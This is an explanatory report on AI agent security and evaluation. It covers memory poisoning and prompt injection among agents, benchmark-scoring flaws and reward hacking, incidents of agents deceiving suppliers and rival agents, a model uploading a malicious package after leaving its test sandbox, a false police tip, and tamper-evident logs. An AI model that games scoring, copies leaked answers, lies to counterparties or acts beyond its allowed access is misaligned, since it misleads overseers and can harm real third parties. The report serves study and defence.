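Useful ideas also spread on the platform. One agent wrote a post about privacy that became popular, and others later echoed it when refusing attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research does not report how often this happened. The refusals are encouraging, but they may not show that the agents had become better at judging what they read, because they seem to have picked up the good advice much as they did the false claim, from a popular post.

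### Do newer models solve the problem?

Newer models are much better at ignoring malicious instructions in text they have just read. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found smaller models such as GPT-4o vulnerable to prompt injection and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune. Microsoft contrasts this with its platform tests, where a single message led agents using models as recent as GPT-5 to reveal private data and pass the message on. This suggests that networks are harder to protect than single agents, but the two tests were different and used different models. The later account of the platform tests says the message spread through more than 100 agents, whereas the original report describes six agents and more than 100 calls to the model.

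The improvement has not clearly carried over to memory. *MemoryDojo* tested its refined text on GPT-5.4-mini and three newer models (GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash). On first reading, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the text 48 to 72% of the time, depending on the memory system, and the newer models obeyed it 3 to 29% of the time. But in later tasks, with every memory system except Memora, all three newer models obeyed it more often than GPT-5.4-mini. With Letta, the rate was 5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

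The refining process targeted Luna, which may explain some of its high rate, but it didn't target the other two. GPT-5.4-mini also ran without extended reasoning, so it may have used its memories less, whether true or false. A model that is better at applying its memories will also be better at applying false ones, unless its training teaches it to doubt some memories.

None of these studies used the best models of late 2026. The ElizaOS tests used models that are now well out of date, and Dash and colleagues used a single open-weight model. *MemoryDojo* tested recent models, but only smaller, cheaper versions. Mythos 5 is the strongest model tested, and its lead in the group experiment is too large to dismiss, but its groups still missed the better option about 15% of the time on problems that a single agent with all the information almost always solved.

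A firm that uses agents today may gain as much from changing the memory system as from waiting for a better model. With Luna and the refined planted text, switching from Letta to Graphiti cut the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed that text from 46% to 9%. Agents with Graphiti also completed 81% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 54% for Letta. After the long run of ordinary conversations, they answered 70% of questions about those conversations correctly, compared with 65% for Letta. Agents with A-MEM answered 77% correctly, but they obeyed the planted text more often than those with Graphiti.

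## Why do benchmark scoring programs accept results that agents have altered?

The ElizaOS researchers used a benchmark to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding which ones an agent completed. Companies use benchmark scores to choose between models, and AI developers use similar scores to train them.

In a typical agent benchmark, the agent works in a container, a closed-off set of files and programs on a larger computer. When the agent finishes, a scoring program inspects what it left behind and decides whether it completed the task. There may be hundreds of tasks with several attempts at each, so people check few of these decisions. If the scoring program runs in the agent's container or reads files from it, the program relies on state that the agent can change.

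### How SWE-bench can accept a false test result

In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix real bugs reported in open-source projects. It submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. The scoring program applies the patch inside a container, runs the project's tests there and reads the results from a log.

The scoring program restores the official test files first, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But it leaves in place other files that the patch added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an added file can change how the testing software reports its results. The log can then show passes for tests that failed, and the scoring program marks the bug as fixed.

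A scoring program has to run the agent's code to find out whether the patch works. The mistake is to trust a log that this code could have influenced. If the code has altered the log, the log is a manipulated source, and the scoring program correctly copies false results from it.

### What BenchJack looks for

Wang's team at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, an AI coding agent that audits benchmarks. It maps how a benchmark scores its tasks, searches for flaws, and tries to get the highest possible score without solving any of them. It must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing the scoring program beforehand, and use only information and actions available to an agent in a normal run.

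The search follows eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from past incidents:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Failed isolation | The agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scoring program believes a log or result file that the agent could have produced |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or online |
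| Running the agent's data as code | The scoring program executes text that the agent wrote |
| Prompt injection | A language model that judges the answer follows instructions in it |
| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected words somewhere |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The scoring program skips a check or treats an error as a pass |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not need |

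Failed isolation and trust in untrusted output often occur together, and Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench as an example of both, but the two flaws need different repairs. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 difficult software tasks, runs the agent and then the scoring program in the same environment, and takes the score from a file there that the agent can write to before scoring begins. Moving the scoring program to another computer would protect the file, but the score could be just as wrong if the program still read a log written by the agent's code.

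### Ten benchmarks, 219 flaws

BenchJack audited ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, its attack worked for only some task types. It also listed 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were not among the most common types of flaw, but a single one usually exposed the whole benchmark.

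The attacks confirm the flaws they used, but much of the list of 219 is based on an AI agent's reading of the code. The score on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, is probably too high, because the program standing in for the agent also answered calls meant for the language model that acts as judge. A real agent would not normally control the judge's answers.

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an audit of eight benchmarks that the same team had published in April 2026. The team's agent scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. By May, BenchJack could get full marks on OSWorld too, so a low score in such an audit may only mean the auditor has not yet found the best attack.

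### Why some repairs failed

The researchers next had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. The original attacks almost always failed on the repaired versions, but BenchJack audited these and found new attacks. The table shows the share of tasks it could still pass without solving them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Still open to attack after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Difficult software projects | 100% |
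| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a command line | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs | 80% |
| NetArena | Running computer networks | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer bug fixes and features | 23% |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 15% |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 8% |
| WebArena | Websites | 6% |

Repairs were most likely to last when the scoring program read data produced by something outside the agent's control. In Terminal-Bench, the agent fully controls the container where the tests later run. The repair put secret markers around the test output so that the scoring program could recognise the genuine part, but the agent could still replace the software that wrote the text between the markers. Any other safeguard inside that container would have had the same weakness.

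MLE-bench failed for a different reason. Its repair moved the answers out of the agent's environment, but the tasks come from public competitions, so BenchJack could match the test questions to published data that included the answers.

The repair to SWE-bench Pro moved the program that interprets the log out of the container and cut off network access. BenchJack's new attack worked only on Python projects and failed on 465 tasks in other languages.

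The team repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks at the bottom of the table. After three rounds, BenchJack could still attack fewer than 10% of the tasks in each. It found no further attacks on two of them, OSWorld and WebArena, though this doesn't prove that none exist.

### Do agents cheat without instructions to?

BenchJack was instructed to break benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show leading models using its attacks in ordinary runs. Three other studies gave agents a normal task and a chance to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

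*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent got a folder with the problem, some of the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit everything in it. The researchers kept other test cases hidden.

On the 145 clearly stated problems, the three agents cheated in 5 of 435 runs. In four, the agent wrote expected answers into its solution (Claude three times, Codex once). In the fifth, Gemini altered the test script, although its solution was correct. In 21% of its runs, Claude also submitted shortcuts that could not solve the general problem. The researchers counted these separately.

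The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents cheated in 9 of 27 runs on these problems. Some of the tests were almost impossible to pass honestly, so the higher rate reflects the faulty tests as much as the agents' behaviour.

The weakest models tamper with scoring programs most often. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve three machine-learning programs and left the evaluation script where the agents could edit it. The agents changed the script in half of the runs. When the researchers scored the work with a clean copy kept elsewhere, the agents' edits to the original no longer affected the result.

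The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-7B-chat, both tiny and old by late 2026 standards. Any edit to the evaluation counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been mistakes. The rate was the same for both models, and two agent designs each did half of the runs, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never. The study is good evidence for using a clean copy, but not for how often current agents tamper.

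### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer agents with an evaluation script that the agents had no permission to change. The shortcut was in the data. In one task, each record belonged to something like a user or device, and the same users appeared in both the training data and the visible test. An agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning a general pattern, and its score would then rise on the visible test but fall sharply on a hidden one with new users.

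Averaged over two language models acting as judges, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. Half of the runs included a warning against this kind of shortcut:

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 59% |
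| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 21% |
| All seven | 60% | 54% |

Kimi's low rate is partly due to inactivity, since it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

These figures include more than deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to also count ordinary optimisation that happened to produce a solution useless on new data. Without the warning, the agent's only stated goal was the best score on the visible test, and looking up a known user's earlier values is a reasonable way to get it. The 54% with the warning is more worrying, because those agents had been told to avoid such shortcuts. Agents often showed that they had noticed the problem. In 35% of the runs that both judges counted as reward hacking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity and submitted the solution anyway.

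### Real benchmark runs

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, looked for cheating in runs that people had carried out for other purposes. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, they used language models to examine 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a run as a violation if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate route to get credit.

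On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% of the 49 tasks compared, and the later Claude Fable 5 had them on 73%. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Settings differed between models, so the falls may partly reflect tighter access rather than better behaviour.

In most of the violations, the agent read the answer without tampering with anything. Developers had already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Pro, and a project's git history, its record of past changes, often still contained the fix. The coding-tool company Cursor found much the same. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions, and that scores fell sharply once Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet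 access.

Agents sometimes interfere with the scoring itself. Luo and colleagues cite work by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which found reward hacking in 30.4% of the runs of OpenAI's o3 on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. METR suggested the difference might be partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the first. The methods METR observed included changing the scoring code while it ran. For 2026 models on coding benchmarks, though, being able to find the answers seems to be a more pressing problem than interference with scoring.

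### What the fixes cost

The strongest protection against tampering is to copy the agent's work out of its container and score it on a separate machine. This takes a second environment and extra time. In Atinafu and Cohen's tests, scoring with protected code lengthened the typical run by 25 to 31%, compared with about 2% in control runs where the agent changed nothing. The separate machine still has to run the submitted code, so the program that decides the score should not rely on what that code prints.

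Restoring files from a clean copy takes less work, but someone has to identify every file that could affect the result. SWE-bench restored the tests but not the other files that could affect the result. One of BenchJack's repairs rejected any patch that changed certain configuration files, so it would also reject a legitimate fix that needed to edit one.

Keeping answers away from agents requires hiding the project's history and limiting network access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes an adapted version that hides the history from the agent, restores it only for scoring, and blocks GitHub. It warns that the official copies may remain unpatched and that its own fixes may be incomplete. These restrictions make the test somewhat less realistic, because human developers consult old changes and search the web. Some agents also need a connection to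 reach the model they run on, which is why the repaired MLE-bench kept its network open.

A repair that blocks one way of cheating can leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that sealed the git history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. The repair appeared to work because repeating the recorded cheat failed, but one of seven new attempts found the other copy. They recommend running fresh agents after every repair, which also shows whether agents can still solve the task honestly. Three models had passed one engineering task by downloading a description of a robot, and only one of nine attempts succeeded once the network was blocked.

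Locking the evaluation script and protecting the test data prevent different kinds of cheating. In Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks, each defence stopped one kind and did nothing to stop the other. Neither would have helped with the shortcuts in BaitBench, which take a hidden test on new data to detect. Hidden tests can also fail, since three of Claude's inadequate shortcuts passed them in EvilGenie.

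One of the easiest checks in the Berkeley team's list of 30 is to run an agent that does nothing, and the scoring is broken if that agent scores above zero on any task.

### Can anyone still trust published scores?

BenchJack's results show that someone could have faked a high score on the benchmark versions it audited, but not that anyone did. Finding that out requires records of the actual runs. Wang and colleagues report that such records showed IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the git history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

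The share of passes that involved cheating can exaggerate how much a score is inflated, because an agent may look up an answer it could have worked out. Fable 5 had violations on 36 tasks in Scale AI's comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of those tasks, at least 20 of them without a confirmed violation. This suggests that Fable 5 could have solved many of the tasks without cheating, although Fable 5.1 is newer and may be more capable.

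Comparisons between models are more fragile than single scores. If one model could read the git history and another could not, the gap between their scores may be a poor measure of their difference in ability. NIST reports that when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, models that had been looking up answers there scored about 15% lower.

Scores can also be doubtful because of contaminated training data or flawed tests, regardless of what an agent does during a run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has appeared in models' training data. According to Buntz, OpenAI also found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but three months later BenchJack passed all 731 of that benchmark's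 tasks without solving any.

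## Have AI agents falsified state that other systems relied on?

Agents that altered benchmark results gave false data to a program that existed only to grade them. In four cases published between July and October 2026, AI agents gave, or planned to give, false information to other kinds of system. Two cases were staged, one involved a real package registry, and one involved a real police department. In all four, the agent used a channel that was open to it, so these are cases of misused authority.

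### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic published its migration experiment in August, together with the scout experiment. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use. It did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

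Agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. In one run, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent was writing the program in Rust while a rival's automatic health check looked for a TypeScript version. The check relied on the program's description of itself, and the agent planned to make its version identify itself as TypeScript, which it called "camouflage". Anthropic does not report whether the plan worked.

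This agent meant to deceive the health check, but it had also misread its situation, because its rivals were only following their own instructions. Its instructions gave it a reason to fight but no guidance on handling a conflict.

Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed to a settlement, and as settled by force if one agent locked the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, or the agents never settled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or never settled.

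The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of those runs, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access and made peace. In several others, the agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best, and the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents then dropped the task their own users had given them. Other truces were closer to what a user would want: the agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a person to decide.

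Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do. It also found that more capable models were not necessarily more cooperative, and that they could use force faster. The three instructions were incompatible, which made conflict very likely, so the results do not show how often agents fight in ordinary use.

### Invented bids in a vending-machine contest

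Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the solo version, in which a model gets $500 and one simulated year "to make as much money as it can". In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Their goal is to "make more money than the other models", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

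In the July 2026 Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Opus 5 invented competing bids when it negotiated with its simulated suppliers. A supplier can't see what its competitors have offered, so it has to take the buyer's word or refuse to bargain. TechRepublic does not report whether the suppliers lowered their prices in response to the invented bids.

The rival agents did act on false promises from each other. The Ukrainian account *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how Sol persuaded the others to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched the lower price. Sol then asked the contest's management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. Management sent the same automatic reply to every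 complaint and never intervened.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 still finished second, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400. TechRepublic credits Opus 5 with a record $11,182 in the competition, but that figure came from the solo version.

The invented bids were probably deliberate, although language models sometimes make things up by accident. The bids all served the agent's goal, and similar inventions keep appearing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier model falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. In September, Andon Labs found that three newer models all deceived suppliers, though they did not collude on prices. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, calculated fake price histories, which would be hard to do by mistake.

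TechRepublic blames a narrow profit target and ineffective oversight, and recommends that companies explicitly forbid agents to make false claims to the other side. TechFeed contrasts the findings with Anthropic's announcement, days earlier, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both could be true, because a model can be more honest on average and still lie when lying is rewarded and nobody objects.

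Defenders of the models can argue that this was a game, and that people bluff in games and in real negotiations. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Andon's co-founder answered that a person playing a video game knows it is a game, but it is less clear that models reliably separate simulation from reality.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon's report that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected that its trading partners were fake and thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. A lie to a supplier that the model believes is fake is weak evidence that it would lie to one it believes is real, although it could mistake a real supplier for a fake one.

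### A malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 made that mistake, or at least wrote as if it had, during a capture-the-flag exercise, a cybersecurity test in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the model access to the real internet.

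According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model in one evaluation read that a fictional company's staff would install a certain Python package, which did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. The registry accepted the upload because the model had registered an account, and PyPI's security systems removed the package about an hour later.

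By then, 15 outside systems had installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to examine them, so ordinary developers were apparently not harmed. One firm's scanner exposed its credentials while running the package, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

Anthropic took longer than PyPI to notice. It began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. By the next day Anthropic had found this incident and two others in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic did not give the date of the upload in its July account, but the earliest of the three incidents was in April.

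That account described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mostly to blame. The models had been misinformed about the internet, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe the misinformation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It admitted relying too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

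Several experiments support the change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replies, up from 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before.

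Telling the agent unambiguously that the system was live kept it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Reminding the agent of the exercise's limits made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Mythos 5 therefore seems to have misread the evidence in whatever way let it keep following its instructions to attack a fictional company. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, but when questioned it gave contradictory answers that could not all be honest. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* stresses that the September report contradicts the July explanation. Anthropic had published the July explanation within a week of finding the incidents, which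 partly explains the error.

Mythos 5's false account of its situation could also mislead a later check. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

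In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, but only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one was a Philadelphia police page with a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

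The site accepted and stored the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found it marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports instead that the notification email went to spam. In either version, a spam filter kept the tip from investigators before anyone had to decide whether it was true, and it could have hidden a genuine tip in the same way.

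Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the submission in its logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model sent it. The police learned of it when Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

The model's instructions partly explain what happened. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms. A model looking for an example task on a page with a tip form could easily decide to submit a tip. It still had to invent a witness to do so, and a careful person with the same instructions would have seen that a false statement about a murder could do harm. The published details do not show whether the model expected a detective to read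 the tip or treated the form as practice material.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't explain the false tip well, because nothing had blocked the model. Loose instructions and poor judgement seem a better explanation. Anthropic has since changed its training and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

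### Who finds these cases, and who reports them

Anthropic is the main source for three of the four cases, all of which involve its own models. This may make its models look worse than those of companies that publish less, but Anthropic also decided what to investigate and how to describe it. However, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the break-ins, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

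Two real cases are too few to estimate a rate, and both occurred in a developer's tests. Anthropic considers behaviour like the package upload unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards are running. The false tip was much less serious, but it happened during a routine web task with no instruction to attack anyone.

The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Anthropic missed a fourth break-in in its July review and found it in August, among test runs left out of the first search. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic could run that scan because it had kept the records. A company that doesn't log its agents' actions may learn of a false submission only if the recipient complains.

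## What do hashes, signatures and tamper-evident logs prove?

A company that keeps its own records of its agents' actions can change those records before anyone else sees them. A digest exposes a change to a record if someone outside the company stored the digest before the change. Storing one for every record soon becomes impractical, so tamper-evident logs summarise all their records in a single short value.

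### Hash chains

The simplest such log is a hash chain, in which each digest covers one record and the digest before it. Suppose the seller's ledger holds eight delivery records:

*h_i* = hash(*h_(i−1)*, record *i*)

The last digest, *h_8*, is the head of the chain and depends on all eight records. If someone edits record 5, *h_5* through *h_8* all change. A buyer who noted the head earlier can recompute the chain and see that it now ends in a different value.

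The buyer must keep the head where nobody who controls the ledger can reach it. Otherwise, whoever controls the ledger can edit record 5, recompute the later digests and present a chain with no broken links. Cutting off the last few records is even easier, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which proposes controls for long agent runs, describes the final record as the most attractive target. That record holds the verdict on whether the run succeeded, and no later record covers it.

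Checking a single record in a long hash chain is slow because the verifier has to recompute the chain from that record to the head. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimate that checking one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million would require about 800 MB of evidence. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree combines digests in pairs. The ledger's software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes neighbouring digests together until only one, the root, is left. In the table, H(5–6) is the digest that covers records 5 and 6.

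| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Root | H(1–8) |
| Second | H(1–4), H(5–8) |
| Third | H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8) |
| Records | H(1), H(2), H(3), H(4), H(5), H(6), H(7), H(8) |

Suppose record 5 is the entry for order 117 and the buyer already has the root. To prove that the ledger includes this entry, the seller sends the entry and three hashes: H(6), H(7–8) and H(1–4). The buyer then does the following:

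1. Hash the entry to get H(5).
2. Combine H(5) with H(6) to get H(5–6).
3. Combine H(5–6) with H(7–8) to get H(5–8).
4. Combine H(1–4) with H(5–8) and compare the result with the root.

The three hashes are an inclusion proof. If someone has changed the entry from four crates to forty, H(5), H(5–6), H(5–8) and the root are all different, while the other eleven hashes in the tree stay the same. The buyer's result no longer matches the stored root, and the seller cannot find other hashes that would make it match.

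A proof for *n* records needs about log₂ *n* hashes, because each step up the tree doubles the number of records covered. A proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

A log's operator normally signs the root together with the number of records and the time. Anyone can later use this signed tree head to show that the operator vouched for exactly those records.

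Readers also need to know that a growing log has kept its old records. Suppose the buyer saved the root, H(1–4), when the ledger had four records. When the ledger reaches eight, the operator sends the buyer H(5–8) as a consistency proof. The buyer combines it with the saved root, and the result matches the new root only if the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes may need several hashes, but the number still grows only with the logarithm of the log's size.

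### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can still keep two ledgers, one with four crates for order 117 and the other with forty. It shows the first to the seller's auditor and the second to the buyer's agent. Every inclusion and consistency proof passes, because the operator always generates each party's proofs from the ledger that party was shown.

The auditor and the buyer could catch this by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of records, both signed by the operator, prove misconduct. Crosby and Wallach therefore want auditors to exchange the roots they receive, or the operator to publish each root where everyone can see it. But a payment agent that reads a ledger every few seconds has no particular reason to contact the ledger's other readers.

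Independent witnesses can compare the roots. Each witness stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any root without enough witness signatures. If a ledger has five witnesses and readers require three signatures, any two groups of three share at least one witness. Two conflicting versions of the ledger could therefore both be accepted only if some witness broke the rules and signed both. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol.

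A witness does not have to read the delivery records, so witnessing takes little work and the records stay private. For the same reason, a witness's signature is not evidence that the crates arrived.

### From newspaper notices to public logs

Newspapers served as witnesses before any of these protocols existed. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed ways to stop people from back-dating documents, even with help from the company that supplied the time stamps. One was to link the documents' digests in a chain, so that nobody could later insert a document between two others. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and was still printing its latest hash in the *New York Times* in 2018. To rewrite the chain without detection, Surety would have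 had to replace the copies of the newspaper that readers and libraries already owned.

Many earlier log designs assumed a trusted author, but Crosby and Wallach treated the log's operator as untrusted and required it to answer challenges with inclusion and consistency proofs. They also wrote, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." Whatever the data structure, at least one honest auditor must check the log.

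Certificate Transparency put Merkle trees into everyday use. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm a website's identity, and in 2011 intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued valid certificates for sites they did not own. Engineers at Google responded with public logs of certificates, which site owners can search for any they did not request. Chrome and Safari have required most public certificates to be logged since 2018, and Firefox has since 2025. A log first issues a signed promise to include a certificate, so the website need not wait for it to be added. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, explains that anyone who has seen the promise can later demand an inclusion proof. A log that cannot supply one has not operated correctly. The final text was published in December 2021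 as an experimental standard, but working logs have mostly kept to the original 2013 design or moved to a simpler one that serves the log as static files.

The logs help only if someone reads them. From February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued a series of certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the network company that runs it. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until outsiders raised the matter in September 2025. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing.

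Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has a similar public log called Rekor. It holds signatures and build attestations, including those for many packages on npm and PyPI. Someone who steals a developer's identity can still sign malware through Sigstore, but the signature appears in the log, which the developer can monitor.

### Which false entries a log exposes

If an intruder changes order 117 from four crates to forty, the log reveals the change only if the root hash had already reached the buyer or a witness, so the operator needs to send out root hashes often. Recovering the original figure requires a copy that someone kept.

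The other three kinds of false entry pass every proof, just as they pass a signature check. A log of Ostium's price reports would have preserved the false ones along with the true ones. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit, noting that a malicious client of their log "could insert garbage". Such a log can still help a buyer who later sues a lying seller, because the seller cannot withdraw the entry for forty crates or claim to have reported four.

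Correcting an honest error requires a new entry. If a clerk types forty by mistake and adds a correction as record 9, the log keeps both entries, and the buyer's agent will overpay if it stops reading before the correction.

### Authenticating what one model passes to another

Some agents exchange data that people can't read. A language model stores intermediate numbers in a key-value (KV) cache as it processes text, and a second copy of the same model can continue from that cache as if it had read the text. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) built a system in which several specialist agents each hold part of the evidence on a question. Each specialist sends a short written message and its KV cache to a coordinator, which answers the question.

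Passing caches seemed to help. On 65 problems with the small model Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 34% correctly with caches and 23% with only text. That gap could be chance, but on 7,405 questions from a second benchmark the figures were 45% and 24%. The caches were also a serious weakness. Randomly corrupting one specialist's cache cut accuracy on the first benchmark to zero, and a checker that read the written messages missed much of the damage because the messages still looked plausible. A filter for unusually large numbers caught this random corruption on all 65 problems, but it caught none of the changes that the researchers designed to stay within the normal range. Those changes cut accuracy from 32% to 8%.

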